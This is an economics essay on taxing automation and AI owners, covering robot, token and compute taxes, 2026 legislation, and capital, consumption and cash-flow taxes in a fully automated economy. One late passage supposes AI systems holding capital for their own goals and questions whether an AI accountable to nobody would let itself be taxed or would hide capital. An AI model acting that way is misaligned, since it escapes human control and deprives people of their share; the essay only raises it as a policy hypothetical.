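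Existing taxes may also favour machines. Suppose 30 of the bakery worker's 100 goes to the government and she takes home 70, while the machine is untaxed. If she would have worked for 60 and has no other job, replacing her uses 80 of resources to save 60 worth of her time. This leaves everyone together 20 worse off, even though the bakery gains 20. Bill Gates had this kind of distortion in mind when he said the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The cleanest remedy would be a lower tax on wages, but the government would then need to raise the money elsewhere.

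There is a reasonable case for a low, temporary robot tax. The case is strongest while many displaced workers can't change occupation, and it weakens as they retire or as wages stop mattering.

### When each firm ignores its rivals' customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) make a different argument for taxing automation that doesn't depend on concern for equality. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces spending on its rivals' products as well as its own. Because each firm ignores the damage to its rivals, they all automate more than is good for their own profits.

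One of the paper's numerical cases, scaled to a wage of 100, has seven equal firms.

- A task costs 100 with a worker and 30 with AI, so automating it saves 70.
- Automation gets harder as it spreads. Fitting AI into the next task costs 35 when a firm has automated 35% of its tasks, and 65 when it has automated 65%.
- Displaced workers get back 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits. They would have spent half of the other 70 on the sector's products, so each automated task removes 35 of spending.
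- The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only 5.

Automating a task saves a firm 70 and loses it 5, so each firm stops when fitting AI into the next task would cost 65, by which point it has automated 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count their combined loss of 35 and stop at 35%. Compared with no automation, profit would be up by about 6.1 per task at 35% but only 1.6 at 65%. A voluntary agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because any firm could gain by breaking it.

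A basic income doesn't change this choice. It adds the same amount to every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so the 70 and the 5 stay the same. Benefits paid only to people who have lost their jobs do affect it, because they replace some of the lost spending.

A proportional tax on profit doesn't change the choice either. With a 40% tax, the firm keeps 60% of the saving but bears only 60% of the lost sales and the cost of fitting AI in, so it still stops at 65%. This holds only if the tax treats all costs alike. A profit tax that let firms deduct wages immediately but machines only slowly would discourage automation, while extra deductions for machines would encourage it.

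A tax per automated task does work, because a firm pays it only when it automates. The right amount is the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N),

where ℓ is the spending lost per automated task and N is the number of firms. With seven firms and a loss of 35, the tax is 30. Each firm then sees a saving of 40 instead of 70, subtracts its own loss of 5 and stops at 35%. Giving workers shares in their firms helps much less. Even if they received all the profits, firms would still automate about 61% of tasks.

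Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test many of their assumptions. Falling wages shrink the saving from automation and narrow the gap between 65% and 35%, but they don't close it. Better AI widens the gap, since each firm hopes to take customers from the others. New firms can also widen it, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss. A basic income could attract new firms by making the sector more profitable. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead.

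The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spent half of their profits there, firms would still automate about 61% of tasks. A more serious problem is that the model covers only one sector. Owners may spend the rest of their profits on other things, or on new machines that other firms build. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model with many sectors to make the problem worse, because layoffs in one sector would reduce sales in all the others. That would happen if total spending fell. But if owners' spending and investment rose enough to replace what workers no longer spent, some sectors would shrink while others grew, and firms as a group would not lose demand.

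Another doubt is that the calculation leaves out customers' gains from lower prices. In the basic model, the sector makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so weaker demand only lowers the price. Customers with incomes from outside the sector can then buy more for their money. Because the calculation counts the firms' lost revenue but not this gain, the loss it shows for the sector's firms and workers may not be a loss to society. When they discuss more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure misses gains from lower prices.

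The trap has shown little sign of appearing so far. It would produce falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but American corporate profits reached a record share of income in the third quarter of 2026. The problem should also fade in a post-labour economy. Displaced workers would have few wages left to lose, and ten people who owned parts of every firm would bear most of any lost sales, so they would have a reason to hold back on automation. The model helps sort policies by whether they change a firm's decision to automate, but it is weak evidence for a tax as high as 30% of the wage.

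### Robots, computing power or tokens

A government that wants to tax automation needs something it can measure. It could tax robots, but the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks, "What counts as one robot?", in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A factory could replace ten small robots with one large one that does the same work. Computing power is easier to find because it sits in large buildings with electricity meters. But the same chips can run a search engine or a weather forecast, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out how hard it is to say which of that electricity use counts as AI use.

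The third candidate for a tax is AI output. Companies usually charge for AI models by the *token*, a piece of text that the model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing a percentage of the bill. They consider this as easy to audit as a tax on computing operations and less harmful to innovation. Cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If that failed, they would use an average for the type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model. The country where people use the AI would collect the money, even if the computers were elsewhere.

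A tax on the number of tokens would fall unevenly, because models divide text in different ways and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Taxing the price of tokens instead reduces the differences between models but not those between languages, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates. Firms can also run a model on their own computers without buying any tokens, a problem they leave for further research.

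The choice also depends on what the tax is for. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use from a token tax, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, which would make it a kind of consumption tax. A company that replaced its call centre staff with AI would pay no token tax. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to raise money without distorting production, but such a tax can't slow layoffs.

| Tax | What it falls on | Effect on the decision to automate | Main difficulty |
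|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or running robots | Discourages firms from replacing manual workers | Defining a robot |
| Compute tax | Chips, servers or computing operations | Raises the cost of all AI, including research | Separating AI from other computing |
| Token tax on all sales | AI output sold to firms and households | Discourages firms from replacing office workers | Firms that run their own models |
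| Token tax on households only | AI output that people use themselves | None | Telling private use from business use |

### Laws and proposals by December 2026

The new taxes enacted in the United States fall mostly on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Virginia has introduced the country's first tax on the electricity data centres use but kept a sales-tax exemption for their equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The news aggregator PulseAugur reports a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and expected revenue of about $600 million a year.

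Some Virginia counties tax the equipment too. AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers* reports that in 2025 Henrico County raised its yearly tax on data centre computers from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value, or $26,000 on servers assessed at $1 million. Prince William County charges $3.70 per $100 on all business computers. These are in effect taxes on compute, although a company can avoid them by building in another county. South Korea's so-called robot tax, by contrast, changed a tax credit for investment in automation and did not tax robots.

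In Congress, the nearest thing to a tax on automation is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. A firm that ran a freely available model itself to reduce its workforce costs would also owe the tax, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This rule deals with part of the problem that Irwin and colleagues leave open, but tax inspectors would have to establish why the firm was using the model.

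Several other proposals would tax the industry in different ways.

- Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in September 2026 to tax AI use, digital advertising and AI firms' excess profits. It had no co-sponsors, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).
- Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a national tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, Thomson Reuters reports.
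- Senator Bernie Sanders has called for taxes on automating technology in general and an end to full deductions for equipment, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank.
- Senator Mark Warner would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05%, which is a small cost for a proposal that they criticise.

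Most of these proposals come from Democrats. Leddy said in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that Republicans in Congress had been largely quiet on the subject.

The House bill's starting rates would do little to slow automation. AI costs 30 per task in the seven-firm example, so a 3% tax on its price adds 0.9 even if the seller passes all of it on. Firms would then automate 64% of their tasks instead of 65%. Cutting that share to 35% would take a 100% tax.

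The bill would raise its rates as unemployment climbed above 5%, but that trigger could easily miss job losses from automation. In November 2026, American unemployment fell only because people left the workforce. If automation drove people out of the workforce, the tax could likewise stay at its lowest rate. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better trigger, because it accounts for those who have stopped looking for work, and few people retire that young.

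## Taxing owners without reducing investment

Once wages have almost disappeared, the money to support everyone else has to come from the owners. In the example economy, restoring the 990 to their old incomes takes about half of what the machines produce. The choice between taxing what owners earn, what they own or what they spend strongly affects whether the state can take that much and still leave them a good reason to build machines.

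### Why saving sets the growth rate

An *AK economy* is a model in which output is proportional to the stock of machines and needs no human labour. The name comes from its equation, Y = A × K, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is how much each unit of machines produces. Extra machines don't need extra workers, so the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. If A stays the same, output grows at the same rate as the stock of machines, which grows only when somebody saves.

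To fit the example economy to this model, we assume that wages fall from 5% of income to nothing and that machines earn 20% a year after wear and tear, so the 100 million of output comes from 500 million of machines. How much owners save depends on their patience, which is measured by the *discount factor*, β, the weight they give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. A standard value is 0.96. We again assume logarithmic utility, and write c for this year's spending, c′ for next year's, r for the return and t for the capital income tax rate.

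1. A dollar that an owner doesn't spend today becomes 1 + (1 − t)r dollars next year.
2. An extra dollar of spending is worth 1/c to the owner this year. Seen from today, an extra dollar next year is worth β/c′.
3. The owner saves until one more dollar saved is worth the same as one more dollar spent, so 1/c = β(1 + (1 − t)r)/c′.
4. Rearranging gives the factor by which spending grows each year:

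c′/c = β(1 + (1 − t)r).

Under this plan, an owner spends 4% of all wealth each year, including that year's return, and keeps 96%. The stock of machines therefore grows by the same factor as the owner's wealth. Without a tax, that factor is 0.96 × 1.20 = 1.152, so the economy grows by 15.2% a year. With a 50% capital income tax, it is 0.96 × 1.10 = 1.056, so the economy grows by 5.6% a year. After 20 years, the untaxed economy is 5.7 times as large as the taxed one.

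Nearly all the tax money comes out of investment. Without a tax, people spend 24 million and invest 76 million in the first year. The tax raises 50 million, almost exactly what the 990 need. Once they spend it, total spending is 72 million, which leaves only 28 million for new machines. Spending out of machine wealth falls only slightly, from 24 million to 22 million.

These growth rates depend on how willing owners are to wait. The *intertemporal elasticity of substitution* is the percentage by which people raise next year's spending relative to this year's when the reward for waiting rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility sets it at 1. If it is 0.5, growth is 7.3% without the tax and 2.8% with it. After 20 years, the untaxed economy is then 2.4 times as large as the taxed one, compared with 5.7 times when the elasticity is 1.

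Higher tax rates can make the economy shrink. In the example, growth stops at a tax rate of about 79%, and at 100% the stock of machines falls by 4% a year. Growiec and colleagues find that a 100% capital tax, paid out equally, would produce the equality of "fully automated luxury communism" while the owners kept their machines. But their framework deliberately leaves people's preferences unspecified and assumes that households will save enough, so it can show how a tax divides income in a given year but not how much income there will be later.

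While the economy still needs workers, a capital income tax lowers output but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on technology. Each extra machine earns less than the last, and owners stop adding machines when the after-tax return only just compensates them for waiting. That return is about 4.2% a year when β is 0.96. With a 50% tax, machines have to earn 8.3% before tax, so owners keep fewer of them. If the capital share is 40% and σ is 1, output ends up 37% lower than it would be without the tax.

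Wages also end up 37% lower. Albrecht's main argument against taxing capital while labour still matters is that the owners' after-tax return goes back to what it was and workers bear the cost. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would end up with about 50 of every 100 units the economy used to produce, down from 60. A worldwide agreement on the tax wouldn't prevent this, since savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

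Taxing owners in an AK economy slows growth, and the loss compounds every year. Wages don't fall because there are none. *Public Policy and Economic Growth* (King and Rebelo, 1990) found that raising income tax by 10% can do 40 times more harm in models of this broad type than in the standard model limited by labour.

Faster growth isn't always better, because people have to spend less now to achieve it. According to *Public Finance in Models of Economic Growth*, governments have a reason to subsidise investment only when some of the benefit goes to people other than the investor, for example when one firm learns from another's new factory. In that case, owners invest too little even without a tax, and a tax on capital makes them invest even less.

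### The zero-tax results and their weak points

The classic argument against taxing the normal return is that the tax falls hardest on people who wait longest to spend their savings. If savings earn 20% a year, a dollar saved for one year grows to $1.20 without a tax and to $1.10 with a 50% tax on each year's return, so the tax reduces what the saver can spend by about 8%. Over 20 years, the dollar grows to about $38 without the tax and to less than $7 with it, a reduction of 82%.

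In 1976, the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a government able to tax earnings should, under fairly broad conditions, not tax the normal return on saving. The main condition is that how much people work doesn't affect how they divide their spending between goods or between years. A progressive tax on earnings can then reduce inequality as much as a tax on saving can, while distorting people's choices less. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that a tax on saving discourages work as well as saving, because people work partly to spend the money later.

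Hemel points out that the theorem describes a society at the "beginning of history", before anyone has built up a fortune. In the example economy, by contrast, inequality comes from who owned the machines at the start, and there are no earnings to tax.

Two results from the mid-1980s seemed to rule out a permanent capital tax. In Kenneth Judd's model, workers spend everything they receive and capitalists own all the capital. Judd concluded that even a government that cared only about workers would stop taxing capital in the long run, because the tax would shrink the stock of machines and so lower wages. Christophe Chamley reached the same conclusion in a model with identical households and a government that can borrow. Many economists came to treat a zero capital tax as the benchmark.

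Straub and Werning (2020) re-examined both models in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* and found that neither supports such a general conclusion. In Judd's model, the best policy for workers depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution.

- If it is below 1, owners who expect higher taxes later save more now to protect their future spending. The extra machines raise wages and revenue in the meantime. The government therefore does best to promise taxes that rise over time, and they never return to zero.
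- If it is above 1, owners who expect lower taxes later save more now. The best tax falls to zero, but when the elasticity is only slightly above 1 it can take centuries to drop below 1% of wealth a year.
- If it is exactly 1, the best tax settles at 1 − β of wealth a year.

With β at 0.96, the last of these rates is 4% of wealth. Machines in that economy earn about 8.5% a year before tax, so the tax takes roughly half the return. This is almost the same as the tax that leaves workers with 50 instead of 60 in the long run. Workers still prefer it because it pays them more in the earlier years and they discount the future too. Judd was right that a zero tax gives workers the highest income in the long run, but they would have to give up years of revenue to get there.

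Straub and Werning report that most economists find an elasticity below 1 more plausible. In that case, if nothing caps the tax, the policy that is best for workers in the model eventually runs the stock of machines down to the lowest level the economy can sustain, and workers' own spending falls towards zero. Few people would follow that policy to the end. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, traces the whole dispute to an unstated assumption in Judd's work about how saving responds to taxes, and considers the opposite assumption equally plausible.

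Both original models need workers. Straub and Werning mention one 2006 study of an AK economy, by Marco Bassetto and Jess Benhabib, which gives a condition under which the median voter would choose to tax capital indefinitely when the elasticity is below 1. In the example economy, the median voter is one of the 990.

So no theorem rules out taxing the owners' normal return. The better argument against it is that a tax on spending might share the income just as well while slowing growth less.

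### Taxing what owners spend

Suppose the state charges a 100% tax on everything people buy, so that goods worth 1 dollar before tax cost 2 dollars. An owner with a dollar can buy 50 cents' worth of goods now, or invest the dollar at a 20% return and buy 60 cents' worth a year later. Waiting brings 20% more goods, the same as without the tax. A 50% capital income tax would instead cut that gain to 10%.

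Korinek and Lockwood build their main proposal on this. In their AK economy, a consumption tax that stays at the same rate forever doesn't distort saving, however high it is. If the state pays the revenue out equally, each person's spending becomes a mix of what their own machines would have paid for and the economy's average spending. At a tax rate of T, the average has a weight of T/(1 + T), which is one half at 100% and nine tenths at 900%. As the rate rises, everyone's spending approaches the same amount while investment stays efficient.

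The table applies this to the example economy, with all revenue paid out equally.

| | No tax | 50% capital income tax | 100% consumption tax | 900% consumption tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 15.2% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Total spending in the first year, before tax | 24 million | 72 million | 24 million | 24 million |
| Each main owner, first year | 2.16 million | 2.03 million | 1.09 million | 238,000 |
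| Each of the other 990, first year | 2,400 | 52,000 | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| Each of the other 990, after 20 years | 41,000 | 155,000 | 224,000 | 370,000 |

Any of these taxes leaves the 990 better off than no tax for a long time, and even the capital income tax does so for about 35 years. The 900% consumption tax becomes better for them than the capital income tax after ten years, and is far better after 20.

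A consumption tax causes a problem in the early years, though, because it doesn't change how owners divide their money between spending and investment. At first there is only 24,000 a head to share out, compared with the roughly 64,000 that each of the 990 had before automation. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government can always replace a capital income tax with a higher consumption tax in a way that leaves everyone at least as well off. In the example, replacing the 50% capital income tax with a 100% consumption tax would meet that condition, but each of the 990 would see their spending fall from 52,000 to 13,000 and would wait about 16 years to get ahead. The model counts this as a gain because it assumes people are patient enough to see it as one, which a person with rent to pay might not be.

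The rates are also far higher than any government has tried. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that, because Americans spend about two thirds of their income, a consumption tax of 37.5% could raise a quarter of output and replace all present American taxes. In the example economy, people spend 24% of output, so raising a quarter of output would take a rate of 104%. At 900%, the state would collect and pay out 216 million a year, more than twice what the economy produces, because people also pay the tax when they spend the money the state gives them.

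Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, is less concerned about this. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a published comment on the paper, he expects AI to create so much wealth that fairly low consumption taxes would be enough, and notes that most rich countries already have such taxes. Low rates would be enough if owners spent a good part of their income, but if they reinvest three quarters of it, the tax falls only on the remaining quarter and the rates have to be high.

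A tax rate that rose with spending would bring back the penalty on waiting to spend, though it would look fairer. When everyone's spending grows by 15% a year, people move quickly into higher tax brackets, so later spending is taxed at a higher rate than earlier spending. To avoid this, the state would have to raise the brackets as fast as the economy grew. A flat rate with an equal payment is simpler, and it still takes a larger share of income from people who spend more.

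Korinek and Lockwood accept that there is a practical limit to how high consumption taxes can go. The taxes cost money to run, some people evade them, and the state can't tax everything. For example, a tax on goods makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves the time spent washing up by hand untaxed, so it encourages people to wash up by hand. Once the need to keep people working no longer holds tax rates down, such distortions could become the main limit. Korinek and Lockwood would then set the highest rates on goods that are used together with untaxed time or with sales that are easy to hide.

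Once the consumption tax reaches its ceiling, a tax on capital income becomes worthwhile again. At a low rate, it discourages only savings that were barely worth making, so the loss is tiny, and the revenue goes mostly to people with few machines. If the consumption tax can't go above 100%, adding a 10% capital income tax would raise what each of the 990 can spend in the first year from 13,000 to 23,000 and reduce growth from 15.2% to 13.3%. They would be able to spend more than they could without the tax for about 33 years. The best rate is higher when ownership is more unequal and lower when saving responds more to the tax.

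Taxing large inheritances may reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. Trammell and Patel argue that people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. They cite evidence that around half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But this evidence comes from ordinary savers, and an owner who wants to build a family empire may respond quite differently.

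### Effort, broken promises and power

Korinek and Lockwood leave work out of the AK economy, so a tax can't affect anyone's effort. But owners might still oversee their machines, for instance by stopping a bad project or deciding which risks to take. Suppose an owner's oversight adds 100 to output and the owner receives all of it. With a 900% consumption tax, that 100 buys goods worth only 10 before tax. A worker would get the same reward with a 90% wage tax, and with a responsiveness of 0.3 the owner would do about half as much overseeing. The tax could therefore discourage work by owners and anyone they hire.

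In their analysis of economies with labour, Korinek and Lockwood combine very high consumption taxes with subsidies for work, though they admit this would be hard to carry out. Here the state would have to add 900 to every 100 the owner earned from overseeing. It would also have to work out how much of a firm's profit came from the owner's effort and how much from the machines, and with a subsidy that large, every owner would try to misreport profit as pay.

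The damage depends on how much human judgement still matters. If AI can oversee the machines as well as people can, losing half of the human oversight does no harm. But if people still decide where 76 million a year of new investment goes, the loss could be many times what they earn for deciding.

Evasion also saves owners more money as the tax rate rises. With a 900% consumption tax, a car priced at 100 before tax costs an owner 1,000, but it costs only 100 if the owner's company buys it as business equipment, which the tax exempts. Robots would make it even harder to tell investment from personal consumption. A robot that works in a factory during the week and cooks for its owner at weekends is partly an investment and partly a luxury, and inspectors would have to work out how much of each.

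A consumption tax doesn't affect saving only if owners expect the rate to stay the same. Trammell and Patel warn that if the state can't commit to a rate, the rich may move their spending to years when the tax is low. Suppose there is no consumption tax yet, and owners expect one of 900% next year. A dollar buys a dollar's worth of goods today, but would buy only 12 cents' worth next year if invested in machines until then. Owners would stop building machines and build palaces before the tax began. If they instead expected a 900% tax to fall to 400%, a dollar would buy 10 cents' worth today and 24 cents' worth after a year invested in machines. They would put off their spending, and the payments to everyone else would shrink.

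A new consumption tax works best as a surprise. Korinek and Lockwood show that in an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 900% tax is equivalent to a 90% levy. Neither can discourage saving that people have already done. But a government that has taken wealth by surprise once may be tempted to do it again, and owners who expect this may invest less.

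Hemel treats this temptation as the central problem of taxing capital. He cites Stanley Fischer, who showed in 1980 that once people have finished saving, even a well-meaning government would want to take everything they had saved, whatever it had promised. Japan carried out a one-time levy with a top rate of 90% in 1946–47, but in the unusual conditions after the war. A constitution could forbid further levies, but later governments can reinterpret or ignore it. Low taxes today may not reassure owners either. If they let fortunes keep growing, political pressure to seize those fortunes also grows, and owners who expect a seizure may invest less.

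A government that can't bind its successors doesn't always end up taxing capital more heavily. Straub and Werning show that when the elasticity is below 1, a government gains by announcing high future taxes, because owners respond by saving more now. Once they have saved more, it may prefer to tax them less than it announced.

A consumption tax also does little about the power that comes with wealth. With the 900% tax in the example, each main owner spends about 11 times as much as one of the 990 but still holds about 890 times as many machines. An owner who wants to control the machines and cares little for luxury can keep nearly all of that power by spending almost nothing. Trammell and Patel conclude that only redistributing capital itself would spread this power. They also discuss requiring owners to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. This would limit how fast fortunes grow,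 but it amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, so it directly reduces investment.

Weinzierl gives another reason to tax capital even at some cost to growth. He argues that taxes help people accept the political and economic system as legitimate, which the standard theory leaves out. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, and he expects voters to insist on these taxes even more if AI makes its owners enormously rich. He adds that discouraging some investment would be a minor concern in a world of plenty. That is harder to accept for an AK economy, where even a moderate tax can make the economy several times smaller within a generation than it would otherwise be. But investment may fall anyway if the public stops seeing the system as legitimate.

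### When the machines' income never reaches people

A tax on spending raises nothing from income that nobody spends. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which most output goes back into more machines. This could happen if a handful of owners have everything they want to buy, or if AI systems hold capital and use it for their own goals. Taxing the capital then becomes the main way for other people to get a share.

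In the model, an AI owns all the machines, uses part of the output for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on the tax. The state chooses how much to take each year, much as a forester decides how many trees to cut. In the steps below, K is the stock of machines at the start of the year. By the end of the year, after production and the AI's own spending, the stock has grown to R × K.

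1. The state takes a share τ of this for people to spend, so they get τRK.
2. The AI reinvests the rest, so next year's stock is (1 − τ)RK. The stock, and people's spending with it, grows by the factor (1 − τ)R every year.
3. Raising τ slightly gives people more in every year. With logarithmic utility, each small increase adds well-being in proportion to 1/τ a year. Over all future years, discounted by β, this comes to 1/((1 − β)τ).
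4. It also slows growth. The cost is in proportion to 1/(1 − τ) after one year, twice that after two years, and so on. Discounted in the same way, this comes to β/((1 − β)²(1 − τ)).
5. The gain and the cost are equal when

τ = 1 − β.

With β at 0.96, the best tax is 4% a year on the whole stock of AI-held capital, including the year's return. If R is 1.2 and the stock starts at 500 million, it grows to 600 million in the first year. The state takes 4% of that, or 24 million, which is 24% of what the machines earned in the year. Each of the 1,000 people gets 24,000 in the first year, and the payment grows by 15.2% a year. Each payment equals what they would choose to spend if they owned all the machines in equal shares.

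The best tax rate depends first on human patience, β. It would be 1% if β were 0.99 and 10% if β were 0.90. The rate doesn't depend on how productive the machines are or how much the AI spends on itself. This is only because, with logarithmic utility, two effects of faster growth cancel out. Faster growth raises the return on leaving capital invested, but it also makes people richer later, so they have less need to save.

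With a different elasticity, productivity does matter. Korinek and Lockwood give a general formula, in which s is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution:

τ = 1 − β^s × R^(s − 1).

With s at 0.5, the best tax in the example is about 11%. Each person's first-year payment rises from 24,000 to about 63,000, close to what the 990 earned before automation, and growth drops to 7.3%. These changes all come from changing s, which economists can't measure precisely. The formula helps show what the choice depends on, but no government should use it to set an exact tax rate.

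The result also assumes that the AI accepts the tax. In the model, it spends the same share of its resources on its own goals at any tax rate, and it never hides capital or moves it out of reach. Weinzierl doubts that this assumption makes sense if people are no longer in charge. He asks why an AI would then let anyone tax it, and suspects that taxation would have lost its meaning.

His objection is convincing for an AI that is accountable to nobody, but much weaker when people still run the state and the only difficulty is that the owners spend very little. The same calculation applies to these owners if the government gives no weight to their spending. It would also apply to a non-profit organisation that ran AI for the public's benefit. The organisation would spend 1 − β of its resources on people each year and reinvest the rest, so no tax would be needed.

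Governments could start from company taxes, which already apply to legal entities that aren't people. But most company taxes let firms deduct wear and tear and interest payments, and Korinek and Lockwood note that this comes close to exempting the normal return on capital. A tax on AI-held capital would have to cover that return, so governments would need to limit those deductions for the entities it covered.

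Governments would also need better statistics to know when such a tax had become necessary. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among people could fall even as the human-owned part of the economy shrank, so a government that watched only the gap between rich and poor might think things were improving. The share of output that people receive would be a better warning sign.

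## Telling the return owners need from the return they do not

Owners may need a high return to keep investing. In the AK economy, every machine earns 20% a year and the next one would too, so a tax on that return slows the building of machines. Rent is income that owners don't need, because they would do just as much without it. A landlord with the only plot beside a power station can lose most of the income from it, and the plot will still be there. Korinek and Lockwood therefore argue that even tax rates close to 100% on rent would not reduce investment, as long as governments can identify it. But a tax inspector sees a single profit figure that combines rent and the normal return.

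### A tax that shares the cost

A *cash-flow tax* separates the two returns without anyone having to measure them. Firms deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately, then pay tax on everything it brings in.

Suppose the tax rate is 60%, and an owner who needs a 10% return is considering two projects that cost 100 each. Deducting a project's cost cuts the owner's tax on other income by 60, so the owner puts up only 40 for it.

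| | Project paying 130 after a year | Project paying 110 after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Return without tax | 30% | 10% |
| Owner puts up, with the cash-flow tax | 40 | 40 |
| Owner receives, with the cash-flow tax | 52 | 44 |
| Return with the cash-flow tax | 30% | 10% |
| Present value of the cash-flow tax | 10.9 | 0 |
| Return with a 60% income tax | 12% | 4% |

The cash-flow tax reduces the owner's costs and receipts by the same 60%, so the rate of return doesn't change and both projects go ahead. The state gives up 60 on each project at the start. A year later it collects 78 from the first, which at 10% a year is worth 70.9 today, so it gains 10.9. It collects 66 from the second, which is worth 60 today, so it gains nothing. A 60% income tax would stop the second project, along with any other that pays at least 110 but less than 125.

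*The Unworkable Solution* (Davidson 2025), a critique of plans for a cash-flow tax in Australia, compares the state to a silent partner that takes a constant share of money in and money out. Davidson objects that the state would have to know every firm's cost of capital, and cannot. This objection is wrong if the state gives the deduction its full value at once, because the tax calculation does not use the 10% and only the owner needs to know it.

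The objection does apply to another tax on rent, the *allowance for corporate equity*, under which firms pay tax on their profit minus a set return on shareholders' money. According to *Issues in the Design of Taxes on Corporate Profit* (Devereux, 2012), such an allowance would leave firms' decisions about how much to invest and whether to borrow broadly undistorted. With a 10% allowance and a 60% rate, the second project owes nothing, and the first owes 12 after a year, which is again worth 10.9 today. But if the government sets the allowance at 5%, the second project owes 3, which leaves the owner a return of 7%, and the owner drops the project. *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022) points out that an excess profits tax can work in the same way. It depends just as much on the size of the allowance.

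Borrowing can turn a cash-flow tax into a subsidy. Suppose the owner borrows the 40 at 10% and deducts the 4 of interest as well as the 100. This saves another 2.4 in tax, enough for a project that pays only 104 to break even, although the resources could have earned 110 elsewhere. The simplest version of the tax therefore ignores loans and interest, but firms can exploit that too. A company that sells robots for 100 could charge 80 for the robot and take the other 20 as untaxed interest on a payment plan. Davidson notes that banks would need a separate tax for the same reason.

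Machines that owners bought before the tax began never got the deduction, so the tax is in effect a 60% levy on their value. In the example economy, the tax would collect 60 million on the first year's output of 100 million and give back 45.6 million for the 76 million of new machines. That leaves 14.4 million, or 14,400 per person, and growth stays at 15.2%. A consumption tax of 150% would have the same effect. If no machine earns any rent, the levy on old machines is all the tax can raise in present value. Restoring the 990 to their old incomes costs about 50 million a year on top of what they still earn, so whether the tax can fund this depends largely on how much rent there is.

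### Where the rent might be

In modelling that Davidson discusses, the economist Chris Murphy estimates that 54% of Australia's company tax base is rent from land, minerals and industries with few competitors. If 54% of machine income in the example economy were rent, a 60% tax on it would raise about 32 million a year, and raising the full 50 million would take a rate of 93%. Either amount would change what a government could afford. But Murphy's earlier estimate was 41%, Australia has an unusual amount of mining, and the share depends on how much of the profit in concentrated industries one counts as rent. The Productivity Commission, which advises Australia's government, has been cautious about the idea. Its *Five pillars of productivity inquiries* recommends a cash-flow tax of only 5%, alongside lower company income taxes.

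Land is the clearest case of a return that owners don't need. *The Taxation of Land and Property* explains that the supply of land is fixed, so a tax on its value discourages nothing useful and tenants won't pay more because of it. Suppose a plot brings in 10,000 a year and buyers want a return of 5%, so it sells for 200,000. A 60% tax on that income leaves 4,000 a year, so the price drops to 80,000. The next buyer still earns 5% and in effect pays none of the tax. Whoever owned the plot when the tax was announced loses 120,000, which is harsh on someone who saved for years to buy it.

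A land tax would raise little. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at around 5%, with few signs of a rise. A tax can't take more than that share, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it earned. In the example economy, 5% of output is 5,000 a head, about a tenth of the extra 50,000 or so that each of the 990 needs to get back to their old income. Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, but it may stay low for a long time before that. A land tax could therefore become the main tax at that late stage of automation but cover only a small part of the cost of supporting people until then.

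Korinek and Lockwood list other things that may be fixed in supply, such as radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. Some of these are not completely fixed. Mining companies find new deposits when they expect to profit from them, so a heavy tax on ore would discourage exploration if it ignored the cost of unsuccessful searches. Similarly, the price of a farm includes both the land and the irrigation system someone built on it. Korinek and Lockwood show that if the government can't tell the fixed part from the part people built, the best single tax rate on both is higher than it would be for machines alone, because some of the tax falls on something whose supply can't shrink.

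Growiec and colleagues also discuss taxing energy, which AI needs in large amounts and which meters already measure. An energy tax could encourage firms to save energy and cut pollution. But it would not mainly be a tax on rent, because somebody has to build the power stations and solar panels.

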